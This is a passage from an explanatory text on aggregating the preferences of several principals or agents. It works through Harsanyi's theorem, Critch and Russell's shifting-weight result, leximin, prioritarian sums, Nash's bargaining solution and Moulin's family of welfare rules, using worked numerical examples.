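| Policy Y | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian like Bentham would choose X, but a group that follows Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights would choose Y. That group gives extra weight to the well-being of people who have less of it.

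Harsanyi replied that Sen was only changing the vocabulary. If individuals and society both satisfy the axioms, society still ranks policies by a weighted sum of these utilities. Refusing to call them welfare, he wrote, would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, who accepted the weighted sum but disputed whether the utilities in it measure welfare.

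Greaves defends Harsanyi, though she thinks he missed Sen's point. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had fixed what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Words such as "well-being" and "happiness" could refer to several different scales. If so, the dispute is about the meaning of words. Harsanyi chose one way of making a vague idea precise and then showed that the utilitarian formula holds for it, rather than confusing utility with some other definite quantity.

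That defence is strongest when the numbers come only from preferences over lotteries. A designer may also have figures from elsewhere, such as satisfaction ratings or hours of computing time. These are separate scales with their own units, and Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding them, even if everyone prefers higher figures. The designer would first have to show that the people concerned choose between lotteries as if maximising the expected value of those figures.

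### An indivisible good and a coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption that a group should follow expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, or it can toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, both policies have an expected sum of 1, so the utilitarian rule is indifferent. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

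The relevant axiom, independence, says that if we prefer lottery p to lottery q, we should also prefer a mixture of p with a third lottery to a mixture of q with that lottery in the same proportions. So a group that is indifferent between A having the good and B having it must also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss between them. This seems reasonable for an individual. If you don't care whether you get red or white wine, you have no reason to care whether a coin decides. But in a group, A and B each care who gets the good, so the group may have a reason to care whether a coin decides.

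Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other axioms. Under the first, which is weaker than independence, if a group is indifferent between two lotteries, swapping the odds in a draw between them makes no difference. Under the second, which contradicts independence, if a group is indifferent between two lotteries but some members prefer the first and others the second, the group prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one. They prove that the group's welfare function must then be quadratic, so it can include products of the individuals' expected utilities as well as the utilities themselves. With the function u_A + u_B + u_A·u_B, for example, giving the good to A scores 1 (expected utilities of 1 and 0), the coin toss scores 1.25 (½ and ½), and a draw in which A has one chance in three scores about 1.22 (⅓ and ⅔).

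Harsanyi answered in 1975 that giving moral importance to randomisation leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but keep the preference for coin tosses. One difficulty is that, by the same formula, the group should toss again every time the coin lands. If A wins, giving A the good scores 1, while tossing again scores 1.25. To avoid this, the group must remember that B has already had a fair chance, so its preferences have to depend on the past.

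Utilitarians can also include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. "A gets the good after a fair coin toss" and "A gets the good by decree" are then different outcomes, and B may value the first more. The sum of utilities can favour the coin toss without any change to the axioms, but only if B's utility function reflects a concern for how the decision was made. Utilitarians can't give this reply in models where an agent's utility depends only on the resources it holds.

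People who care about equality may disagree about the coin toss. If the group could also split the good and give each citizen ½, the sum would be 1 for all three options. Someone who wants equal chances prefers the coin toss to giving the good to A, but sees no difference between the coin toss and the split. Someone who wants equal results prefers the split to the coin toss, because the coin toss always leaves one citizen with nothing. Anyone with this second preference must reject Pareto indifference, since both citizens are indifferent between the split and the coin toss.

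### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem fails when probabilities are personal judgements that differ between individuals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what this means for an agent with two principals.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot's policy is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. If the robot always split the cake evenly, each would get 20, so both prefer the first policy, which works like a bet on the colour.

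A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can't carry out this policy. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's be 1 − r. Giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. These scores don't depend on the colour:

- If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it.
- If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets it.

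When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But at 1/3 Alice never gets more than half the cake, so her expected utility is at most 20, and at 2/3 the same is true of Bob. No fixed weights give both of them an expected utility of 27.

Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change with what the agent observes. At each step, an efficient policy maximises

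w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

P₁ is the probability the first principal assigned to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is that principal's expected utility from now on, also under their own beliefs. The second principal's terms work the same way. In the cake example, with equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the cake scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

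Before the agent acts, each principal's expected utility is an average over possible observations, weighted by that principal's own probabilities. Because the agent can also randomise between policies, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set, and every efficient policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two. When this sum is split up by observation, each principal's part is multiplied by the probability they gave that observation. If both principals have the same beliefs, these probabilities are a common factor that doesn't affect the choice of policy, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

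The weights can shift quickly. If Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three independent observations and Bob gives each 0.1, the ratio of her weight to his becomes 729 to 1. Bob agreed to this because he expected his own predictions to be the correct ones. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the principals still honour it after one of them has lost the implicit bets.

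The usual objection is that Alice and Bob's agreement is spurious. They agree on the policy only because they disagree about the cake, and they can't both be right. If the probability of red is q, Alice's expected utility is 30q and Bob's is 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, while giving each of them half a cake yields a total of 40, so no value of q makes both of them better off than splitting would.

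Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". According to Greaves, he and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed requiring a group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the robot would think red and green equally likely and split the cake.

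Which approach is better depends on the agent's situation. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the result, considers parties who can walk away, such as two nations that might build a powerful AI system together or compete to build their own. Such parties judge a proposal by their own beliefs, so they are more likely to agree to a policy worth 27 to each than to one worth 20. Critch also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which excludes disagreements they could settle by sharing evidence.

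But if an agent knows more than its principals and has good reason to think the cake is red, the bet just gives the cake to Alice. Pitis regards such bets as socially suboptimal when the agent is better informed, and suggests working towards shared probabilities instead. The objection is stronger when the people affected never agreed to bet.

### Principals with different time preferences

Fixed weights also fail when principals agree on the facts but differ in how much they care about the future. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that adds up two objectives, work and play, with equal weights. These could also be the wishes of two people who share a household robot. Each period of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for every period of delay. Each period of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth.

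| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent makes the same calculation and again prefers to play first, so it never starts work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose a group follows expected utility theory, satisfies Pareto indifference, gives every member some influence and sticks to its plans. If its preferences can't depend on the past, all its members must discount the future at the same rate, because fixed weights require the group's discount rate to equal each member's.

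The remedy is again to let the weights change, with the agent multiplying each objective's weight by its discount factor after each period. After one period of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Starting work now scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

With these factors, the weight on work relative to play grows 1.8-fold each period, so it is more than 350 times as large after ten periods. If the objectives belonged to two people, the patient one would soon control nearly every decision. The plan also serves the principals' initial preferences, even if they later change their minds. As a compromise, Pitis suggests gradually reducing the influence of past weights, so that current preferences count for more. In an example where the principal comes to want only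 occasional play, one version of this method has the agent play once, work for 14 periods and then play every tenth period. By the original preferences, that plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the plan that ignores the change.

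## Giving priority to the worst-off agent

Under the utilitarian rule, the cluster groups adopt Plan 2, in which A's utility of 20 makes up for the 2 that B and C each receive. A group that objects to this can judge each plan by the utility of the worst-off member. The lowest utilities in Plans 1 to 5 are 0, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so Plan 5 is best by this measure.

### Maximin and leximin

The maximin rule chooses the outcome whose lowest utility is highest. Only the lowest utility counts, so (5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 9) tie, even though the second is a Pareto improvement on the first. Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each outcome's utilities from lowest to highest and choosing the outcome with the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ. It therefore chooses (5, 5, 9), which has the higher utility in the third position. Leximin agrees with maximin whenever the lowest utilities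 differ, and its best outcome is always efficient.

Ties under maximin can matter a great deal. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, three agents share two resources, so at least one agent gets nothing, the minimum utility is always 0, and maximin ranks every allocation equally. The largest sum comes from giving both resources to agent 2, with a utility profile of (0, 17, 0). Under leximin, agents 1 and 3 get one resource each, for a profile of (5, 0, 6).

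Leximin ranks the cluster plans in the order 5, 3, 4, 2, 1, which places the inefficient Plan 4 above two efficient ones. No scores can reproduce the leximin ordering for all possible profiles, but *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives a weighted sum that approaches it, in which the lowest utility has weight 1, the next α, the next α² and so on, with α close to 0. For the five plans, α = 0.1 is small enough to give the leximin order.

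### Rawls's case and shared systems

Rawls rejected the use of probabilities behind the veil of ignorance. He pointed out that people there choose for life and can't go back if they turn out to be unlucky, and argued that they would therefore make sure that even the worst position was acceptable.

Under egalitarian principles, no agent may improve its position at the expense of a poorer one. An agent's owner is bound by the result, so a guaranteed minimum has some appeal, particularly if the owner helped to pay for a shared satellite. But this is a reason to use maximin only if the owners are very cautious or can't estimate their prospects. The Pléiades partners could estimate theirs, and they rejected the egalitarian formula.

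### From two-person conflicts to leximin

We can also argue for leximin from simpler judgements about two agents. Under the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, transferring utility from a better-off agent to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and leaves their total unchanged. For example, moving from (2, 8) to (4, 6) is an improvement under this principle, but the utilitarian rule ranks the two outcomes equally.

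Under Hammond's equity axiom, if the worse-off agent gains, the better-off agent loses and their order stays the same, the new outcome is at least as good as the old one. Moving from (1, 100) to (2, 3) meets these conditions, although one agent loses 97 for the other to gain 1. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) also defines a strict version, in which the new outcome is better. The Pigou-Dalton principle differs from the strict version only in requiring the total to stay the same.

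Peter Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto (every Pareto improvement is better) and his own axiom. In *A characterization of maximin* (2013), Bosmans and Ooghe prove a similar theorem by a method that shows where the absolute priority comes from. To compare Plan 1 with Plan 5, we can construct three imaginary profiles between them, each at least as good as the one before.

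| Profile (A, B, C) | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| (22, 0, 0), Plan 1 | |
| (23, 1, 23) | Everyone gains |
| (4, 2, 23) | B gains 1, A loses 19 and B is still behind A |
| (4, 3, 4) | B gains 1, C loses 19 and B is still behind C |
| (5, 5, 5), Plan 5 | Everyone gains |

Plan 5 is therefore better than Plan 1. The same method works for any two profiles with different minimums, however many agents there are and however much the others lose. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that if a group follows leximin whenever only two members have a stake in the choice, it must follow leximin in every choice. The result assumes that members can have any utility functions and that the group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on the members' utilities in those two outcomes.

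Bosmans and Ooghe obtain maximin instead of leximin by adding continuity and weakening strong Pareto so that it applies only when everyone gains. Continuity means that small changes in utilities cause only small changes in the ranking. Leximin violates continuity because it ranks (4, 10) above (4, 5) but (3.99, 10) below (4, 5). When utilities are estimated, a rounding error can therefore reverse the ranking.

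d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, give another reason for leximin, based on what the group can compare. Suppose it can tell who is better off than whom, but can't compare the size of one agent's gain with another's loss. They assume strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond's condition about irrelevant outcomes, and they give no influence to agents who are indifferent between all the outcomes. It follows that in conflicts of the kind Hammond's axiom covers, either the worse-off agent always wins or the better-off agent always does. A compromise would have to weigh a gain against a loss, which this group can't do. Excluding the rule that always favours the better-off leaves leximin. If the group can compare gains but not levels, the same basic conditions lead to the utilitarian rule.

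If we square every utility in the cluster example, each group's order of preference stays the same, and so does the order of who is better off than whom. Leximin still selects Plan 5, but the plan with the largest sum changes from Plan 2 to Plan 1, which now totals 484 against Plan 2's 408. Moulin reports that leximin is the only ordering that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle and never changes under a common rescaling of this kind.

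### Bob, Mary and equitable deals

Agents that trade could try to make the worst-off agent's utility as high as possible by making only deals that reduce inequality. Endriss and Maudet show that this can fail, using an example in which Bob and Mary divide a bottle of wine and an empty glass.

| Bob holds | Mary holds | Bob's utility | Mary's utility | Gap | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
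| Glass | Wine | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Wine | Glass | 12 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Both | Nothing | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Nothing | Both | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

If Bob starts with the glass and Mary with the wine, no deal can reduce the gap between their utilities, but swapping would raise the lowest utility from 3 to 5. They can only exchange whole items, so they can't transfer utility in arbitrary amounts. Allowing Pareto improvements wouldn't lead to the swap either, because it lowers Mary's utility by 2.

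Endriss and Maudet therefore define an equitable deal as one that raises the lowest utility among the agents taking part. The swap qualifies, although it widens the gap. Any sequence of equitable deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest possible minimum. Trading must stop for the same reason as with Pareto improvements, except that each deal moves the group up the leximin order instead of raising the sum. If an allocation with a higher minimum still existed, moving to it would involve every agent at the current minimum and leave all the participants above that minimum, so the move would be an equitable deal.

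Agents may keep trading after the lowest utility has reached its maximum. In one of Endriss and colleagues' examples, the agents' utilities go from (0, 6, 9.5) to (5, 6, 8.5) when agent 3 gives agent 1 an item, and then to (5, 6.5, 8) when agent 3 gives agent 2 another. The second deal is equitable but doesn't help agent 1, who is worst off. Agents 2 and 3 can't know this without asking agent 1, because they compare only their own utilities.

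The deals can also be complicated, even when agents value each item at 0 or 1 and add up the values. Suppose A holds nothing and wants only item 1, B holds item 1 and wants items 1 and 2, and C holds items 2 and 3 and wants both. The utilities of A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 2. If B gives A item 1, B drops to 0, and if C gives B item 2, B and C just swap utilities, so neither deal is equitable. Making both transfers at once gives each agent a utility of 1, but that deal involves all three agents. To reach the largest sum in problems of this type, passing one item at a time was enough.

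Equitable deals require more of agents than ordinary trade does. Mary has to know Bob's utilities as well as her own, on a common scale, and she has to accept a loss. Endriss and Maudet argue that an autonomous agent need not be selfish, because it can make its own decisions while following rules it agreed to when it joined the society. Its owner might not let it join, however (a later section covers compliance).

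### Small gains at any price

Harsanyi attacked the absolute priority in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy and would gain decades, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin still favours the cancer patient, because that patient is worse off either way.

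Rawls had replied to this kind of example in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. This reply protects his theory but weakens the case for using maximin in software. A satellite schedule is also a small-scale decision, so its designers need a separate argument for maximin.

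Bosmans and Ooghe report Hammond's reply that his axiom is demanding only if we can compare the sizes of gains and losses between people. If we can't, it makes no sense to call the gain tiny and the loss huge. This reply works for a group that knows only who is better off, but it doesn't help the cluster groups, which have agreed on a common scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers also doubt that the distinction between comparing levels and comparing gains matters much in practice. Once we allow comparisons between people, they see no natural reason to compare levels but not gains.

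Even people who care mainly about equality can object to giving priority to the worst-off agent. Bosmans and Ooghe compare the utility profiles (10, 100, 1000, 1000) and (11, 11, 1000, 1000). Hammond's axiom supports the second because the worst-off person gains 1 at the expense of someone better off. But the person who loses 89 was also far behind the top two, and the second profile is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures.

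Risk creates a further problem. Suppose two agents can either have 5 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 12 and the other nothing. Each expects 6 from the toss, so both prefer it. A group that applies leximin to the final outcomes must refuse, because one agent will end up with 0. If the choice comes up only once, the group can defend its refusal by pointing to the loser. That defence is much weaker if the choice comes up a hundred times, because with independent tosses the agent who is behind at the end will have more than the certain total of 500 about nine times out of ten. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent therefore has to decide whether to apply the rule to each decision or to the agents' long-run totals.

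### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Under leximin, an agent that gets little utility from each unit of a resource can receive nearly all of it. Suppose A gets a utility of 1 from each hour on a computer, B gets 0.1, and they have 11 hours to divide. Leximin gives A one hour and B ten, so each gets a utility of 1. Giving A all 11 hours would produce a total utility of 11 instead of 2. If B found the hours even less useful, it would receive more of them. An agent can therefore gain by understating its utility, as Moulin points out.

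Moulin's example of a shared radio shows that leximin also rewards inflexibility. Two of the five listeners each like a single station that no one else likes. The other three each like two of the remaining three stations, and each of those stations has two fans. Leximin plays the two unpopular stations for 2/7 of the time each and the others for 1/7 each, so everyone hears something they like 2/7 of the time. Playing all five stations equally would give the flexible listeners something they like 2/5 of the time and the others 1/5. He thinks the flexible listeners deserve some reward for being easy to please.

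How serious this is depends on what the utilities measure. Moulin considers a town that lies along a single road and must choose a site for a public facility. If nine households live at one end and one lives at the other, the utilitarian rule puts the facility next to the nine, while leximin puts it in the middle. He finds the utilitarian site more appealing for a swimming pool, since the isolated household chose to live there, but prefers the middle for a police station, which meets a basic need.

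Rawls avoided the problem of expensive tastes by applying his principle to primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than to satisfaction. In the computer example, this would mean comparing the hours A and B receive, and each would get 5.5. But when there are several goods, someone has to combine them into one index. Moulin objects that the index imposes the same trade-offs on everyone, including people who would accept a dangerous job for higher pay.

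### Priority without absolute priority

Prioritarians agree that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, but they let a large enough gain to others outweigh it. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the view in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991. We can write it as a sum

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

where g always rises but rises more slowly at higher utilities. The extra weight applies to utility itself, so it comes on top of any tendency for a poor person to get more utility from a dollar. Moulin shows that a sum of this form satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle exactly when g never becomes steeper.

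If g is the square root, the scores for Plans 1 to 5 are about 4.69, 7.30, 7.61, 6.73 and 6.71. The group chooses Plan 3, which neither the utilitarian rule nor leximin selects. For an agent at 4 and another at 100, a small gain to the first counts five times as much as an equal gain to the second. A small transfer from the second to the first is therefore worthwhile if more than a fifth of it arrives. The move from (1, 100) to (2, 3) is not worthwhile, because the second agent loses 97 and the first gains only 1.

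Supporters of leximin can reply that many small gains may now outweigh a serious loss to the worst-off. If g is the square root, raising 21 agents from 100 to 101 is enough to justify lowering another from 4 to 1. A more sharply curved g would require more agents, but some number would always be enough unless the total possible benefit to the others were limited.

Prioritarian rules also need a meaningful zero point. If we add 100 to every utility in the cluster table, the square-root rule switches from Plan 3 to Plan 2, while the utilitarian rule and leximin keep their choices. Utilities derived from lotteries have no such zero. *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* (Sakamoto, 2020) describes results in which full comparability, strong Pareto, anonymity, no influence for unaffected agents and a minimal concern for equity leave only leximin and rules that follow the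 sum of utilities whenever two sums differ. The lack of a meaningful zero helps explain why prioritarian sums are not among them. A designer who chooses a prioritarian rule must therefore justify both the zero and the shape of g. The next section covers a family of such rules between the sum and leximin.

### When only the best-off agent matters

Under the rule that Endriss and Maudet call elitist welfare, an outcome is as good as its highest individual utility. The cluster groups would then have to choose Plan 1, which gives A 22 and the others nothing. The rule suits the designer mentioned earlier, who launches several agents with the same goal and needs only one to succeed. These agents have no separate principals to treat fairly, so giving all the resources to the most promising agent is unfair to nobody.

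Equitable deals have a counterpart here, in which the agents accept a deal if it raises the highest utility among those taking part. A central planner can often use an easier method, which is to give everything to the agent that values the whole set most. This works if extra resources never reduce an agent's utility. Mary would get both the wine and the glass, for a utility of 17.

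## Maximising the product of utilities

Under the Nash product rule, the cluster groups multiply their utilities and choose the plan with the highest product. The products for Plans 1 to 5 are 0, 80, 240, 108 and 125, so they adopt Plan 3. Plan 3 halves A's utility compared with Plan 2 but triples B's and doubles C's, which makes the product ½ × 3 × 2 = 3 times as large. The product depends on how much each agent gains or loses in proportion to what it already has, rather than in units of utility as with the sum. If a plan gives any agent zero utility, its product is 0, however high the other agents' utilities are.

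### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function that equals zero if they don't cooperate. They can agree on a lottery, so any weighted average of two feasible utility profiles is feasible too.

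Nash's solution has to meet four conditions:

- No other feasible profile is better for both people.
- If the feasible profiles look the same when the two people swap places, both get the same utility.
- Removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway makes no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- The unit of either person's utility makes no difference.

He proved that only the profile with the largest product qualifies. We can choose the units so that this profile becomes (1, 1). No feasible profile can then have a sum above 2, because a lottery that gave such a profile a small probability, and otherwise gave (1, 1), would have a product above 1, the maximum. We can therefore add imaginary options to make the feasible set symmetric while still keeping every sum at or below 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from this larger set. It remains available when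 we remove the imaginary options, so by the third condition it is also the solution to the original problem.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, their gains would be 14 and 4. The total gain would be higher, but the product would fall to 56.

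With money, they would choose the exchange with the largest total gain and use a payment to split that gain equally. The cluster groups did this in the earlier side-payment example, when they moved from Plan 5 to Plan 2 and each ended up 3 better off.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived a solution for a more general class of games both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The negotiation model gives a reason to expect self-interested bargainers to reach the solution without an arbitrator. Equally skilled bargainers may not always reach it in practice, though, since copies of the same language model did not always split the gain equally in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

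### A welfare function without a common unit

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, applied the product to a whole society. They set zero utility at an "origin", one of the worst states for every individual, rather than at the result of failed negotiations. They proved that, with this zero, the product is the only social welfare function that satisfies their rationality criteria.

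Moulin similarly shows that the product is the only collective utility function that doesn't depend on the unit of any individual's utility. With two agents, if it makes no difference which agent has which utility, (1, 3) and (3, 1) are equally good. Multiplying the first agent's utilities by 2 and the second's by 4 mustn't change this, so (2, 12) and (6, 4), which both have a product of 24, are also equally good. We can show in the same way that any two profiles of positive utilities with equal products are equally good.

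The product does depend on where each agent's zero is.

| Change to the utilities | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 240 | 108 | 125 | Plan 3 |
| Multiply C's by 7 | 0 | 560 | 1,680 | 756 | 875 | Plan 3 |
| Add 20 to B's and to C's | 8,800 | 9,680 | 6,240 | 4,968 | 3,125 | Plan 2 |

Multiplying C's utilities by 7 multiplies every product by 7, so the plans keep the same order. When plans were ranked by sum, the same change put Plan 5 first instead of Plan 2. After the addition, moving from Plan 2 to Plan 3 raises B's utility by only 18%, from 22 to 26, while A still loses half of its utility.

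Owners therefore can't gain by exaggerating all their preferences equally. Moulin illustrates this with people who share a radio, each of whom likes one station. Maximising the sum can give all the time to a station with a few very enthusiastic fans, but maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, however enthusiastic they are. In the earlier example with two inflexible and three flexible listeners, maximising the product gives all five stations equal time, so the flexible listeners do better than under leximin.

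This protection is a drawback when the agents share a common unit, because maximising the product gives the same result whether an agent that claims to have seven times as much at stake is exaggerating or telling the truth.

### Who sets the disagreement point

In a negotiation, adding 20 to B's and C's utilities means that each would lose 20 more if the parties failed to agree, so the rule switches to a plan that gives them less.

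A strong outside option has the opposite effect. Suppose B and C keep their original zeros, but A could get a utility of 9 by renting computing time elsewhere. We now measure A's utility from 9, so Plan 3 gives A a gain of 1 and the product is 1 × 6 × 4 = 24. Plan 2 gives A a gain of 11, and the product is 11 × 2 × 2 = 44. The groups adopt Plan 2, and A's utility rises from 10 to 20 even though A never rents anything.

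If agents can transfer utility one for one, each gets the value of its outside option plus an equal share of what remains. Two agents who divide 10 hours, and get nothing if they disagree, take 5 each. If A could get 4 hours elsewhere, A gets 4 plus half of the remaining 6, or 7 in total. Each extra hour in A's outside option adds half an hour to A's share. Both agents therefore have a reason to spend resources on alternatives they don't intend to use, or to make the other's alternatives worse.

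This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, but as a principle of fairness it has the same weakness as trade from unequal endowments, because the starting point may be unfair.

Moulin distinguishes two ways to set the zero. If agents can walk away, the arbitrator has to use what each would get by leaving. If they can't, the arbitrator can use the worst feasible outcome for each agent. In his example, Ann and Bob represent two companies that share a shop, which they can set up in three ways.

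| Sales in thousands of dollars | Setup 1 | Setup 2 | Setup 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Bob | 80 | 110 | 150 |

Ann and Bob can divide the year between setups but can't pay each other. Moulin measures their gains from 30 for Ann and 80 for Bob, the least each can sell. The product of their gains is then largest if they use Setup 2 for seven-eighths of the year and Setup 3 for the rest, which gives Ann a gain of 17.5 and Bob 35. Letting each have their favourite setup for half the year would give Ann only 15 and Bob the same 35.

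### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) used their own set of four axioms to derive a different solution, which gives each bargainer the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. Ann could gain at most 30 and Bob at most 70, so each gets about 54% of their maximum, or roughly 16.2 for Ann and 37.7 for Bob. Like maximising the product, this solution doesn't depend on the units of utility. Both methods also guarantee each of n agents at least 1/n of their largest possible gain if the agents can use lotteries or divide time between outcomes.

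The solutions differ in how they treat options that nobody chooses. In another of Moulin's examples, Ann and Bob share two vitamins, 10 grams of each, which their bodies turn into a compound they both need. At first, each gram of either vitamin gives either person one unit of the compound, and both solutions give each person 10 units. Then tests show that Bob gets only half a unit from each gram of the second vitamin. The division (10, 10) is still possible, because Bob can take all of the first vitamin and Ann all of the second. Maximising the product still selects it, but Bob's largest possible gain has fallen from 20 to 15, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution now gives him about 8.6 units and Ann about 11.4.

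For a physical need, it seems wrong to give Bob less because his body uses one vitamin poorly. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also has a practical advantage for software agents. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, an agent could improve its share by adding an extravagant option to the list, even if the group would never adopt it. The product rule prevents this, provided the new option leaves the zeros unchanged.

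### From the sum to leximin with one parameter

Moulin shows that the sum and the product belong to a single family of rules. He starts with rules that are continuous, treat all agents alike and always count a gain to one agent as an improvement if nobody else is affected. He then adds three requirements:

1. **Independence of unconcerned agents.** If an agent has the same utility under two outcomes, the size of that utility doesn't affect how they rank. The rule must then be a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), like the prioritarian rules in the previous section.
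2. **Independence of common scale.** Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. This leaves three possible forms for g(u): uᵖ with p above 0, log u, and −uᵖ with p below 0.
3. **The Pigou-Dalton principle.** Narrowing a gap without changing the total never makes things worse. This excludes values of p above 1. With p = 2, for example, (10, 0) would score 100 and (5, 5) only 50.

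That leaves one parameter, p, which can be any number up to 1. At p = 1, the rule adds the utilities. At p = 0, it adds their logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product. As p goes to minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin, which is not in the family because it isn't continuous.

The table shows how much a small gain to an agent with a utility of 2 counts relative to an equal gain to an agent with a utility of 20.

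| p | Rule | Weight of the poorer agent's gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 1 | Plan 2 |
| 0.5 | | About 3.2 | Plan 3 |
| 0 | Product | 10 | Plan 3 |
| −1 | | 100 | Plan 3 |
| −5 | | 1,000,000 | Plan 5 |
| Falling without limit | Leximin | Unlimited | Plan 5 |

The choice changes from Plan 2 to Plan 3 at p ≈ 0.65 and from Plan 3 to Plan 5 just below p = −4. Groups that disagree a good deal about p can therefore still agree on Plan 3. (A later section covers attempts to estimate p from people's decisions.)

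The sum doesn't need meaningful zeros, and the product doesn't need a common unit. According to Moulin, every other rule needs both. A designer who wants a compromise between the sum and the product therefore needs more information about utilities than either requires. The first requirement, that the utilities of unaffected agents shouldn't matter, is also open to dispute. Someone who judges inequality across the whole group, for example by the Gini coefficient, may think they should.

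Moulin also gives an example in which maximising the product is bad for a productive agent. Two agents each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure, and they need equal amounts of corn and leisure. When both grow one unit an hour, each gets a utility of 10. If the first agent's productivity doubles, leximin raises both to 12, while maximising the product leaves the first agent at 10 and raises the second to 15. Maximising the sum is even worse for the first agent, which gets 6.7 while the second stops working altogether and gets 20, so an agent that expects this treatment has a reason to hide its skill.

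### Lorenz domination

A group that can't agree on p can still use Lorenz dominance to rule out some outcomes. One outcome Lorenz dominates another if the total utility of its k worst-off agents is at least as high for every k, and higher for at least one. When k is 1, this compares the lowest utilities, as the maximin rule does, and when k is the size of the group, it compares total utilities, as the utilitarian rule does.

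| | Lowest utility | Two lowest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Plan 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Plan 4 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Plan 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

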